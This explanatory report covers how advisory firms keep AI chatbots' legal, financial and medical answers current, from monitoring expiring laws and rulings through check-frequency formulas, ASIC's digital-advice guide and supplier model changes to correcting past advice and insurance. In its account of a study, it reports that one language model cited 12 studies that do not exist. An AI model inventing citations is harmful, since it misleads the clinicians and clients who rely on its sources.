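A rule's expiry is easy to overlook because the legislature set the end date years earlier. The United States had temporarily increased its tax credits for health insurance and extended them to households earning more than 400% of the federal poverty level. These changes expired at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions That Expired in 2025*. A chatbot that told a family above that income limit in December 2025 that they qualified would have needed to give a different answer about 2026 premiums, even though Congress had passed no new law.

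The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation publish a list of the dates when federal tax provisions expire, most recently in January 2026, according to KPMG's *Legislative update* (2026). The committee's *List of Expiring Federal Tax Provisions 2024-2034* (2024) generally leaves out provisions whose only time limit is a delayed start. For provisions that end with a taxpayer's own tax year, it gives the date for someone who uses the calendar year. If a deduction ends for tax years beginning after 31 December 2025, a company whose year starts on 1 July keeps it until the end of June 2026. The firm's own list therefore has to record which clients each date applies to.

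End dates can also change. Congress had already extended the insurance credits once. Miller & Chevalier's *TAX TAKE* reports that lawmakers from both parties tried to revive a hiring tax credit after it also lapsed at the end of 2025. The owner should check shortly before the listed date and keep checking for a while afterwards.

A court ruling can change what the law allows even when the statute stays the same. On 16 September 2025 the High Court in England held that people without authorisation couldn't conduct litigation, even under an authorised person's supervision. According to Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment*, this raised the prospect that law firms' routine delegation might be a crime. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 31 March 2026, so unauthorised staff can lawfully conduct litigation if an authorised person supervises them, as New Law Journal's *Mazur no more as clarity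 returns* (2026) reports. The two courts disagreed about the meaning of "carry on the conduct of litigation" in the Legal Services Act 2007, according to the summary of the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026).

A chatbot advising law firms on delegation would have needed two updates in under seven months, and a feed of new legislation would have prompted neither. Watching only for professional guidance would have been slow. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, announced its updated practice note in its publication *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026) on 13 April, almost two weeks after the appeal judgment. An owner who knew about the appeal could have marked the answer as unsettled in the meantime. She would also have had to check older advice, because an appeal court normally decides what a statute has meant all along.

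Only the client can reliably report changes in their own circumstances. A café that tells its accountant about a new address may not think to mention that it now sells wine, which could require a licence and different bookkeeping. The system should record when the client last confirmed each important fact and ask again before relying on an old answer. When the firm sees a change, such as a new billing address, it can also ask what else has changed.

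### Judging whether a change affects the advice

When a notice arrives, the owner compares the old text with the new and works out when the new text starts to apply, and to which events and clients. Then she goes through the items listed under that source and writes the correct answer to each affected test question. For the change to Section 574b, she would have had about nine weeks between publication and the start date. A clerk could forward the notice, but might not see that a small change of wording matters.

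If she decides that a change has no effect, she should record why. A colleague may need to reopen that decision when the firm takes on a different kind of client.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) monitored changes that could affect its COVID-19 guidelines on a large scale. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE staff searched for new evidence every week and checked the progress of relevant trials every month. They also watched for changes in law or policy, drug withdrawals, safety warnings and signs that the disease itself had changed. They used a written framework to discuss each possible reason for an update. Of the 954 recommendations that NICE updated or withdrew, 163 had only minor changes, such as a new link or clearer wording. An advisory firm should also expect to examine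 some changes that don't affect its answers.

### How fast standards change

The best evidence on how quickly advice goes out of date comes from medicine. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* describes a study by Shekelle and colleagues in which 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but half were out of date after 5.8 years. Most handbooks for guideline authors therefore propose a review every three years. Individual recommendations give a better idea of how often a single answer changes, and about 20% of them were out of date within three years, according to research cited in *Continuous surveillance of a pregnancy clinical guideline*. At a steady rate, that is about 0.07 changes per recommendation a year.

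NICE's COVID-19 recommendations changed much faster. McFarlane and colleagues followed 1,182 of them and found a rate of about 0.56 updates or withdrawals a year (0.0015463 a day). The median recommendation lasted 739 days, and the median drug recommendation lasted 335. The pandemic partly explains this fast turnover. The figures also overstate how often advice became wrong, because they include minor edits and some evidence reviews that left the recommendation unchanged.

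Comparable rates for law are harder to find. As of early 2024, 89 federal tax provisions were due to expire between 2024 and 2034, according to Deloitte's *Fiscal cliff in 2025 looms large in JCT’s latest expiring provisions list* (2024). That count doesn't give a rate of change because it leaves out amendments, court rulings and the number of provisions with no end date.

A firm can estimate how often its own sources change from its list of them. If its system relies on 120 provisions and 18 of them changed once each over three years, the rate is 18 / (120 × 3), or 0.05 changes per provision a year. With so few changes, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.08.

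### How often to check

Suppose an answer relies on k provisions, each of which changes r times a year on average, and staff check them all every T years. Just after a check, the answer is current. The chance that none of the provisions has changed t years later is e^(−krt), where e is about 2.718. Averaging this chance over the whole interval gives the share of answers that are current, and the rest are outdated:

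Average outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−krT)) / (krT)

The formula comes from *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina's paper on how often a search engine should revisit web pages. The version here treats the k provisions as a single page that changes k times as often.

With three provisions and a rate of 0.05, krT is 0.15 for yearly checks, and about 7% of answers are outdated on average. For monthly checks, krT is 0.0125 and about 0.6% are outdated. A service that gives 24,000 such answers a year would therefore give roughly 1,700 outdated answers with yearly checks and roughly 150 with monthly checks. The table shows the same calculation for the two medical rates, also with three sources per answer.

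| Changes per source a year | Yearly checks | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the firm's estimate) | 7.1% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 0.07 (clinical recommendations) | 10% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.56 (NICE's COVID-19 recommendations) | 52% | 18% | 6.7% | 1.6% |

The checks also need fixed dates. If staff check each source at random times, averaging once a year, the outdated share is 13% instead of 7%, according to Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for random checking. Some sources then go unchecked for several years, while others are checked twice in a month.

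The calculation leaves out the time taken to correct the system after a check. NICE took an average of 29 days to publish an update once it had identified the need. A similar delay would add about 1.2 percentage points to the firm's 0.6%. Checking weekly instead of monthly would remove only about half a point, so this firm would gain more by correcting the system faster.

The formula is also based on the assumptions that every change makes the answer wrong, that the checker notices every change, and that clients ask at a steady pace through the year. Another assumption is that the provisions change independently of each other, at random moments and at a constant rate. In Shekelle's study, 10% of the guidelines went out of date in the first 3.6 years and another 40% in the next 2.2, so the rate was not constant. An old guideline may therefore need more frequent checks than a new one.

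The assumption of random timing is least realistic for law, because legislatures tend to start and end rules with the calendar year. More than 40% of the 89 expiring tax provisions were due to lapse after 2025. Guidance can also change in batches. Half of NICE's COVID-19 recommendations were still in force after 739 days, but only a quarter were after 781 days.

Suppose each of the three provisions has a 5% chance of changing every 1 January and never changes on any other day. At least one will change on about 14% of those dates. A firm that checks every 2 January gives outdated answers for one day a year at most, or about 0.04% of the time on average. A firm that checks every 31 December could give outdated answers for almost the whole year, and does so about 14% of the time on average. The formula gives 7% for both firms because each checks once a year.

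Monthly checks on the 15th would lower the average to about 0.5%, but all the outdated answers would fall in the first half of January, just when clients are asking about the new rules. The expected share of outdated answers in those two weeks would be 14%.

Firms should therefore tie checks to events. When the gazette publishes an act, the owner enters its start date in a calendar, prepares the correction in advance and runs the test questions on that date. A listed expiry date or a scheduled appeal hearing can trigger a check in the same way. The regular checks are still useful for catching unannounced changes. For a figure that changes daily, such as a mortgage rate, neither method is fast enough, so the system should fetch the figure when the client asks.

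### Asking an AI system to watch for changes

An AI system that could search for changes and propose corrections would save a lot of work. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested this on a guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The guideline is from Onkopedia, the portal of the blood and cancer specialists' societies in German-speaking countries. In August 2025 the researchers gave the 2021 version to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which could both search the web, and told them to look for new trials, drug approvals and international guidelines. The official revision was still confidential and wasn't published until that October, so the models couldn't copy it.

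Two specialists found 30 substantive changes in the official revision. They gave a model one point for each change it predicted fully and half a point for each it predicted in part. OpenAI's model predicted 11 fully and two in part, for a score of 40%, and Google's predicted ten fully and two in part, for 37%. A third doctor, who didn't know which model produced which answers, scored the two models at 38% and 35%.

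The models did best on prominent news. Both found important trial results, and OpenAI's model found all three changes to how doctors classify the disease. But both missed all four changes on radiotherapy, and they scored only 10% on diagnosis and staging, where they missed a new role for PET scans. A clinic that relied on either model would have kept up well with new drugs but not with changes to scans and radiation doses.

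The models also proposed changes that the committee didn't make. They presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care, although the guideline follows European approvals. They tended to list a new treatment as a replacement for an old one where the committee kept both as options. OpenAI's model cited 12 studies that don't exist. About a fifth of each model's sources were news reports. Of the 26 publications that the committee added, OpenAI's model cited three and Google's cited one.

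The test was harder than most of the tasks an advisory firm needs done. The models had to predict how a committee would judge four years of research, for a guideline that the committee largely rewrote. A firm usually only has to notice that the official text has changed, and it can subscribe to alerts for that. The committee may also have overlooked evidence that the models found, and newer models may do better than these two, which date from 2025. The result is most relevant to a clinic that wants to know about new treatments before the guideline is updated, as the rheumatology chatbots' users did.

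The models were much better at narrower tasks. When Knauer and colleagues named a trial and asked for its details, OpenAI's model scored 99% across 80 trials. They also had Google's model flag problems in 28 recently updated guidelines and OpenAI's model vet those problems. The models found an error in a formula for assessing risk in leukaemia, and a passage that called a treatment off-label although regulators had recently approved that use. A person took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline to check the flagged problems. Nobody reread the guidelines in full, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

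These results support giving an AI system a specific document and a specific question. When the gazette publishes an act, the system could compare the old and new text of each listed section and suggest which rules and templates to check. It could also search the firm's own documents for passages that conflict with the current statute. An open-ended search can add leads, provided the owner opens the official source behind each one and checks that it applies in the client's country. She should keep her subscriptions and scheduled checks, because a search that misses more than half of the changes can't replace them.

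A firm can test such a tool before using it by running it for six months alongside the owner's usual checks, without showing her the results. For example, she might find 20 changes that matter, while the tool misses eight of them but reports three real changes that she overlooked. The tool would then be worth keeping as a second check, and her list of subscriptions would have gaps to fill.

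## Updating the system, suspending it and correcting past advice

When the owner of a source standard decides that a change affects the firm's advice, she has to correct the system, get the correction approved and release it. If the change is already in force, clients may be getting wrong answers while she works, so she first decides whether to stop the system from answering.

### Suspending a topic

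She rarely needs to suspend the system if she has enough notice of a change. The gazette published the amendment to Section 574b nine weeks in advance, and the landlords' chatbot gave correct advice until the amendment took effect. Suspension is for changes that apply immediately and for errors discovered late.

Suppose the firm finds on 3 February 2025 that its chatbot still treats emailed objections as invalid, and the correction will take three days. Of the chatbot's 2,000 answers a month, 40 concern tenants' objections, and ten of those depend on the signature rule. Suspending that topic for three days would hold back about four answers, one of which would have been wrong, and a lawyer could easily answer those four clients herself. Suspending the whole chatbot would hold back about 200 answers to prevent the same error. A firm should therefore build a separate switch for each topic in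 advance.

Staff also have to test the switch, because a landlord may write "my tenant emailed to say she's too ill to move" without using the word "objection", and a block triggered by that word would miss the question. The message that replaces the answer should tell the client who will reply and when, because a landlord who gets only a refusal may ask a general-purpose chatbot instead.

### From correction to release

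Staff correct a copy of the system, working through every rule, prompt line, document, template and client field that the register lists for the source. The owner should write the new test answers before she sees the corrected copy's responses, or she may accept its mistakes as correct.

She also keeps the old test questions and adds dates to them. If the firm has 200 questions and the amendment affects six, she changes those six to describe emails sent in December 2024 and keeps their answers the same. She then adds six questions about emails sent in January 2025, bringing the total to 206. The pattern of failures helps show what went wrong.

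| Old-law questions right (of 6) | New-law questions right (of 6) | Other questions right (of 194) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 194 | The copy is ready for sign-off |
| 6 | 0 | 194 | The new text isn't reaching the answers |
| 0 | 6 | 194 | Someone has overwritten the old text |
| 6 | 6 | 185 | The correction has broken something else |

Someone other than the person who made the correction then reviews the changes and test results and signs off the release, leaving the same kind of record as for a letter.

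The new rule should go live on the day it takes effect, but the system needs the text earlier. A landlord might ask in December 2024 whether an email his tenant sends in February will count. The answer depends on the law in February, so the amended section must already be in the store, marked with its start date. If he asks about an email he has just received, the old rule applies, and the chatbot should add that the rule changes on 1 January. Because 1 January is a public holiday, the firm needs a timer to make the switch and someone on call to run the affected test questions on the live system.

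The firm keeps the previous release in case the new one fails, but restoring it also restores the signature rule. If the January release fails on the third day, the firm should restore the December release with the topic of objections suspended.

### A library of dated versions

Pasting a statute's new text over the old is the simplest way to update it, but is wrong whenever past events remain under the old law. If the firm had overwritten Section 323 in July 2021, the chatbot could no longer find the €1 million cap that governs the audit certified in March 2020.

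A library of dated versions keeps both texts. The system answers only from the version that governs the as-of date, and it asks the client for that date if the question doesn't give it. Models did far better with such a library in the experiment by Prior and colleagues. The entries for the auditor's cap might look like this, with invented dates in the last column.

| Cap for an unlisted company outside banking and insurance | In the Commercial Code | Governs audits of financial years that began | Added to the firm's system |
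|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | Until 30 June 2021 | By 31 December 2021 | 4 May 2019 |
| €1.5 million | From 1 July 2021 | After 31 December 2021 | 12 July 2021 |

The second and third columns can lead to different results. For the 2021 accounts certified in April 2022, only the third leads to the right cap. The lawyer who adds a version therefore has to record which events it governs, and the system has to prompt the user for the matching date, which here is the start of the financial year.

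The last column is for finding past mistakes. It shows that the system didn't have the new text from 1 to 12 July 2021, so anyone who asked about future audits on those days may have received a wrong answer.

A court ruling needs different treatment from an amendment. When the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's reading of the Legal Services Act in March 2026, its decision also covered earlier work. If the firm had given the High Court's reading an end date of 31 March, the system would have kept applying it to work done in January. The owner should mark an overturned reading as withdrawn for all dates and keep it only as a record of what the system used at the time.

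### ASIC's guide to automated financial advice

The most explicit official guidance on maintaining an automated adviser dates from August 2016. It is Regulatory Guide 255, *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients*, from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial advisers. The guide covers advice that algorithms produce for ordinary consumers without the direct involvement of a human adviser, and it lists eight things ASIC expects of a firm. The examples in the table are illustrations.

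| What ASIC expects | Example for a chatbot that recommends investment funds |
|---|---|
| Design documents that set out the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, with any decision rules | A chart of the questions that lead to each fund |
| A documented test strategy, with robust tests before launch and regularly afterwards | 300 invented clients with known suitable funds, and a log of every defect and fix |
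| A process for managing changes, including protection against unauthorised access | Only two named people can edit a rule |
| Control over changes, and records describing those made in the past seven years | A stored copy of every release |
| A review and update whenever something may affect the algorithm's currency, such as a change in markets or the law | New tax thresholds, ready before their start date |
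| Controls to suspend advice if an error is likely to cause client loss or a breach of the Corporations Act | A switch for each topic |
| Enough people and technology to supervise the algorithm through adequate and timely review of its advice | A qualified adviser with two days a week for checking |
| Internal sign-off that the firm has followed these steps | A manager's signed record for each release |

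The sign-off in the last row covers the process, so nobody has to approve each piece of advice. A suitably qualified person reviews a sample of the advice for compliance with the law. ASIC warns against treating this review as a "tick-a-box" exercise. It wants reviews to be frequent at first and more thorough after any change to an algorithm. The firm also needs somebody who understands the algorithm's rationale, risks and rules, though not necessarily its code. At least one of its responsible managers must meet the training standards for human advisers.

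If a firm finds an error that is likely to cause loss or break the law, ASIC expects it to start fixing the error immediately and give no advice until the error is fixed. Suspension alone is unlikely to be enough. The firm should also identify and contact the affected clients, review their advice and compensate those who lost money. It may also have to notify ASIC within 30 days of first having reasonable grounds to believe that a reportable breach has occurred.

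Most of this is guidance. ASIC uses "must" for legal duties and "should" or "expect" for what it regards as the normal way to meet them, and a firm may propose another way. ASIC sets no sample size and no deadline for updating an algorithm after the law changes, because the right arrangements depend on the size and complexity of the business. A firm that takes three weeks to correct a tax threshold would have to justify the delay based on the harm it could cause.

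Decimal, which sold software for automated advice, objected that ASIC had made accountability far stricter for digital advisers than for traditional ones (Goh, 2016, *RG 255 potentially blurs lines*). It also expected the line between the two to blur when human advisers automated seemingly trivial paperwork. Decimal had a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its second point is more convincing now that so many advisers draft with AI. ASIC answers that the same law applies to both kinds of advice. Its extra detail on testing is easy to defend, because one faulty algorithm can mislead every client who uses it.

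### Does it still fit?

ASIC has made only minor amendments to the guide, in June 2021 and March 2022, and its *Regulatory tracker 2026* (2026), a list of new and updated ASIC documents, shows none this year. For the exemption that covers simple financial calculators, the guide still cites a 2016 legal instrument that ASIC replaced in March 2026. ASIC revised three other documents on 1 April to reflect the replacement, but the tracker lists no such revision of the guide.

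ASIC has mostly relied on existing law to regulate AI. In July 2025 its chairman, Joe Longo, argued against rushing into AI-specific regulation, which he thought hard to comply with and hard to enforce, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Financial Services*. ASIC's *REP 798 Beware the gap* (2024) examined how 23 licensed firms used AI. It found that 57% of the uses were less than two years old or still in development, and that two firms' arrangements for controlling AI lagged behind their use of it. ASIC expected such gaps to widen. It reissued its advertising guide in June 2026 and now tells firms not to overstate what AI tools and digital advice can do, according to Hall & Wilcox's *ASIC tightens advertising guidance*. In its plan for 2026–27, ASIC promises tougher scrutiny of AI, Martin (2026) reports in *ASIC tightens AI watch, speeds up licensing*.

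Regulatory Guide 255 suits a rule-based adviser best, because a firm can draw its decision tree and store every version for seven years. A language model has no such tree to draw, and a firm that rents the model usually can't store a copy of it. The closest substitute is to keep the prompts, the documents with their dates, the supplier's exact version name, the test results and a log of every question and answer. With these records, the firm can show in 2033 what it told a client in 2026, even if nobody can run the same model again.

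### When the supplier changes the model

A firm's chatbot can start giving different answers even though nobody at the firm has changed it. DeepSeek's customers faced this risk in April 2026.

In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot the same 12 cases on 23 April 2024 and again 11 months later, using the same prompt and account. They asked each chatbot to choose from three or four ways of managing a patient with a thyroid nodule or an early thyroid cancer. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven.

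The researchers judged both sets of answers against the same American and European guidelines, so a new medical standard can't explain the changes in the scores. ChatGPT and Copilot each went from eight answers that matched the guidelines to ten, and Gemini went from five to six. Some individual answers got worse, however, which a clinic that looked only at the overall score would miss. One patient had a nodule that looked suspicious on ultrasound and an inconclusive biopsy. Gemini and Copilot first recommended molecular testing, which the guidelines supported along with a repeat biopsy. Eleven months later, both recommended removing half of her thyroid.

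In one case ChatGPT switched between two acceptable options, so not every changed answer was an error. The study also does not prove that new models caused the changes. Effraimidis and colleagues list two model versions for Gemini but only one each for ChatGPT and Copilot, and they compare one set of answers from each date. A language model can answer the same question differently on the same day, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

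The best protection is to rent a dated model version that the supplier promises not to alter, under a contract that requires notice before the supplier withdraws it. The firm then treats a replacement like any other release, with the full regression test and a new sign-off. It should also run some test questions every day in case the supplier changes the model anyway. If an unannounced change affects ten of the firm's 200 test questions, a random sample of 40 has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so staff should repeat a failed question before concluding that it has.

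A firm that buys its system from someone else is still responsible for it. In one of ASIC's examples, a licensed firm hires a company to build its automated adviser. The firm is still the one giving the advice and has to monitor the algorithm, while the builder doesn't need a licence. ASIC has since called for "proper and ongoing due diligence" on AI suppliers, in its announcement of the 2024 review. Australia's banking and insurance regulator, APRA, wrote to the firms it supervises on 30 April 2026, according to Mallesons' *ASIC and APRA issue call to action on artificial intelligence*. Mondaq's *AI Governance* reports that the letter set minimum expectations for the firms' boards, including on reliance on suppliers.

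A firm that has to pay its clients may be able to recover the money from the supplier. Lawyers quoted in Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?* say this depends partly on the root cause and the terms of the contract. A supplier that changed the model without the promised notice would have a weak defence, but one that sold a general-purpose model with no promise about tax law would probably owe nothing.

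### The look-back

Correcting the system does not help clients who already have the wrong answer. To find them, the firm works out when the fault began and ended and searches its log for that period. Searching by topic tag is quick but misses answers that the system tagged wrongly. Searching the text for "signature", "signed" and "email" will catch some of these.

If the entries in its library are dated, the firm can also ask the corrected system each old question twice, once with the law as it stood when the client asked and once as if the same events were happening today.

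| Corrected answer under the law on the day the client asked | Corrected answer for the same events today | What happened | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs from the original | Either | The advice was wrong when given | Contacts the client, corrects the advice and compensates any loss |
| Agrees with the original | Differs | A later change overtook the advice | Tells the client if it has a duty to, or if a warning could prevent harm |
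| Agrees | Agrees | The advice still stands | Nothing |

A person has to read the answers that differ, because a language model may change its wording without changing the conclusion. Someone should also check a sample of the answers that agree. For example, the firm might replay 6,000 answers, of which the system flags 200. If a lawyer checks 300 of the other 5,800 and finds no errors, up to 1% of the 5,800, or 58 answers, could still be wrong. The firm may want to check more of them if a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

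Staff should first contact the clients with the most urgent deadlines. A landlord with a court hearing on Thursday needs a telephone call today, while one whose tenant has already moved out can wait for a letter. The message should identify the advice, explain what was wrong with it, correct it, and tell the client what to do and by when. Staff have to follow up on urgent cases because clients may not open an email.

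Compensation should put the client where the right advice would have put him. Suppose a landlord relied on the chatbot in February 2025, ignored a tenant's emailed hardship objection and spent €2,400 on a case he lost as a result. With the right advice he wouldn't have sued, so the firm owes him the €2,400. If the hardship claim was sound, the firm doesn't owe him the higher rent a new tenant would have paid, because the existing tenant would have stayed even if the chatbot had given the right advice.

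### When the firm must report a later change

It is less clear what a firm owes a client whose advice was right when given but is now out of date. ASIC's instructions on contacting and compensating clients concern defective advice, and they create no separate duty to write to all such clients.

In the United States, a lawyer's duty to correct past advice depends largely on whether the person is still a client. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) requires a lawyer to tell a current client about a material error, but not a former client if the lawyer discovers the error after the work has ended. If lawyers don't have to tell former clients about such errors, a duty to tell them about later changes in the law would be hard to justify. The rule for wills is more demanding. Under the association's Formal Opinion 210 (1941), a lawyer who has no reason to think that another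 lawyer has replaced him may write to the client about a change that could defeat the will, and might even have a duty to do so.

Doctors may have a greater duty than other advisers to pass on what they learn later. In *Tresemer v. Barke* (1978), a doctor had fitted a woman with a contraceptive device, and a California appeal court allowed her to sue him for not warning her after he learned that it was dangerous. A doctor's silence is harder to excuse than an adviser's failure to correct an old letter about tenancy law, because the patient is in physical danger and relies on her doctor.

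Whether an advisory firm should tell clients about later changes in the law depends largely on what it promised. A landlord who paid for one letter in June 2024 probably can't expect the lawyer to keep checking Section 574b for him indefinitely. If he pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that the firm advertises as "always up to date", he has a much better argument that the firm should have told him about a change. A client who comes back every few months may reasonably believe that the relationship continues between questions. The firm can prevent this misunderstanding by stating in each piece of advice the date of the law it describes and whether the firm will report later changes. When an engagement ends, the firm should confirm in writing that it has ended.

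A general duty to update all former clients would be a heavy burden. A partner who has written advice letters for 30 years would have to keep working for thousands of people who stopped paying long ago, many of whom would have moved or sold the property. Software reduces this burden, because a firm with a searchable log can find and email 500 former clients in an afternoon. Even where no law requires it, a short warning is good practice if the change could cause serious harm and the firm still has a working address.

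### Insurance for one fault and many clients

Professional indemnity insurance pays clients' claims over bad advice, usually up to a limit for each claim and after the firm has paid a fixed first part, called the excess. For example, a policy might pay up to A$2 million a claim, with an excess of A$20,000 and no yearly maximum. ASIC warns that a policy may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. It gives the example of an algorithm that was not updated for new legislation.

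| Loss | Insurer pays if it is one claim | Insurer pays if each client has a separate claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clients lose A$50,000 each (A$5 million) | A$2 million | A$3 million |
| 400 clients lose A$10,000 each (A$4 million) | A$2 million | Nothing |

With 100 large losses, the single claim reaches the limit and costs the firm an extra A$1 million. With 400 small losses, combining them into one claim helps the firm, because each loss on its own would fall below the excess and the firm would have to pay all A$4 million itself. A chatbot is more likely to cause many small losses, so a firm should work out both cases with its own client numbers before asking its insurer to delete the clause. ASIC also advises firms to track monthly growth in clients, tell the insurer about material changes to the business and check the policy for gaps at least once a year. A firm that can't close a gap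 needs enough money of its own to cover it.

AI exclusions could create a new gap in firms' insurance cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injury, property damage and advertising claims, so the exclusions don't directly affect professional indemnity. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion that could also remove AI-related claims from professional liability cover. McArdle and Benz describe insurers' questions about approved tools and checked outputs, which suggest that other insurers would rather distinguish between careful and careless firms than exclude AI claims. At each renewal a firm should look for "artificial intelligence" in the exclusions and ask in writing whether the policy covers advice that an AI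 system drafted and a person approved. It should ask separately about AI advice that nobody approved.

During a look-back, the firm should call its insurer before it offers anyone money, because many policies restrict what a firm may admit or pay without the insurer's consent. The call shouldn't delay a warning to a client who is about to act on bad advice.

### A change with five days' notice

In October 2025 ASIC published a letter setting out when it didn't intend to act against certain breaches by businesses that deal in digital assets such as cryptocurrencies (Regulation Tomorrow, *ASIC updates INFO 225 and issues a class no action letter*, 2025). The businesses had until 30 June 2026 to apply for a financial services licence or change the one they had. On 25 June ASIC replaced the letter with one that had a wider scope and gave them three more months.

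The following example, including its numbers, is invented. A compliance firm in Sydney has a chatbot that advises such businesses. The chatbot doesn't recommend financial products to consumers, so Regulatory Guide 255 wouldn't cover it, but the same steps apply.

| Date | What happens | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 to 24 June 2026 | The chatbot correctly gives 30 June as the deadline | 460 |
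| Thursday 25 June | ASIC extends the deadline; the chatbot still gives the old one | 14 |
| Friday 26 June, 9 a.m. | The owner reads ASIC's notice and suspends the topic before anyone else asks | 0 |
| Friday to Sunday | Staff answer questions on the deadline by telephone | 9 |
| Monday 29 June | The firm tests, signs off and releases the correction | |
| Thursday 1 October | The extended deadline has passed, and the next version goes live | |

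The register lists a rule, a prompt line, two documents and a reminder email. The reminder is the most urgent, because on Monday the system is due to tell the 150 clients who haven't applied that they have one day left. The owner cancels the reminder on Friday morning. She also reads the new letter in full, since changing only the date would leave out the businesses that the wider scope now covers. She adds the letter to the library beside the old one and writes five test questions, including one about a business that only the new letter covers.

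The look-back also starts on Friday. The 14 clients who asked on Thursday may have got advice that was already wrong, so a lawyer checks when each answer was given and finds that all 14 came after ASIC's announcement. She calls the clients. Twelve have done nothing yet, but two have each paid a consultant a non-refundable A$2,500 to finish an application over the weekend. The firm calls its insurer, then repays the two clients A$5,000 in total.

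The other 460 clients had correct advice. Of these, 310 have already applied, and a note in the firm's next newsletter is enough for them. One of them paid for urgent help on 10 June, but the firm owes him nothing because the deadline was 30 June when he asked. The firm emails the remaining 150 on Friday afternoon. It promised updates to 110 of them. The other 40 are former clients to whom it probably owes nothing, but one of them might be about to close a business that now has three more months. Staff telephone the 35 clients who haven't opened the email by Monday noon.

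Both letters stay in the library after September. If a client asks in October whether ASIC's position covered her business on 10 July, the system answers from the June letter. If she asks about 10 May, it uses the letter from October of the previous year.
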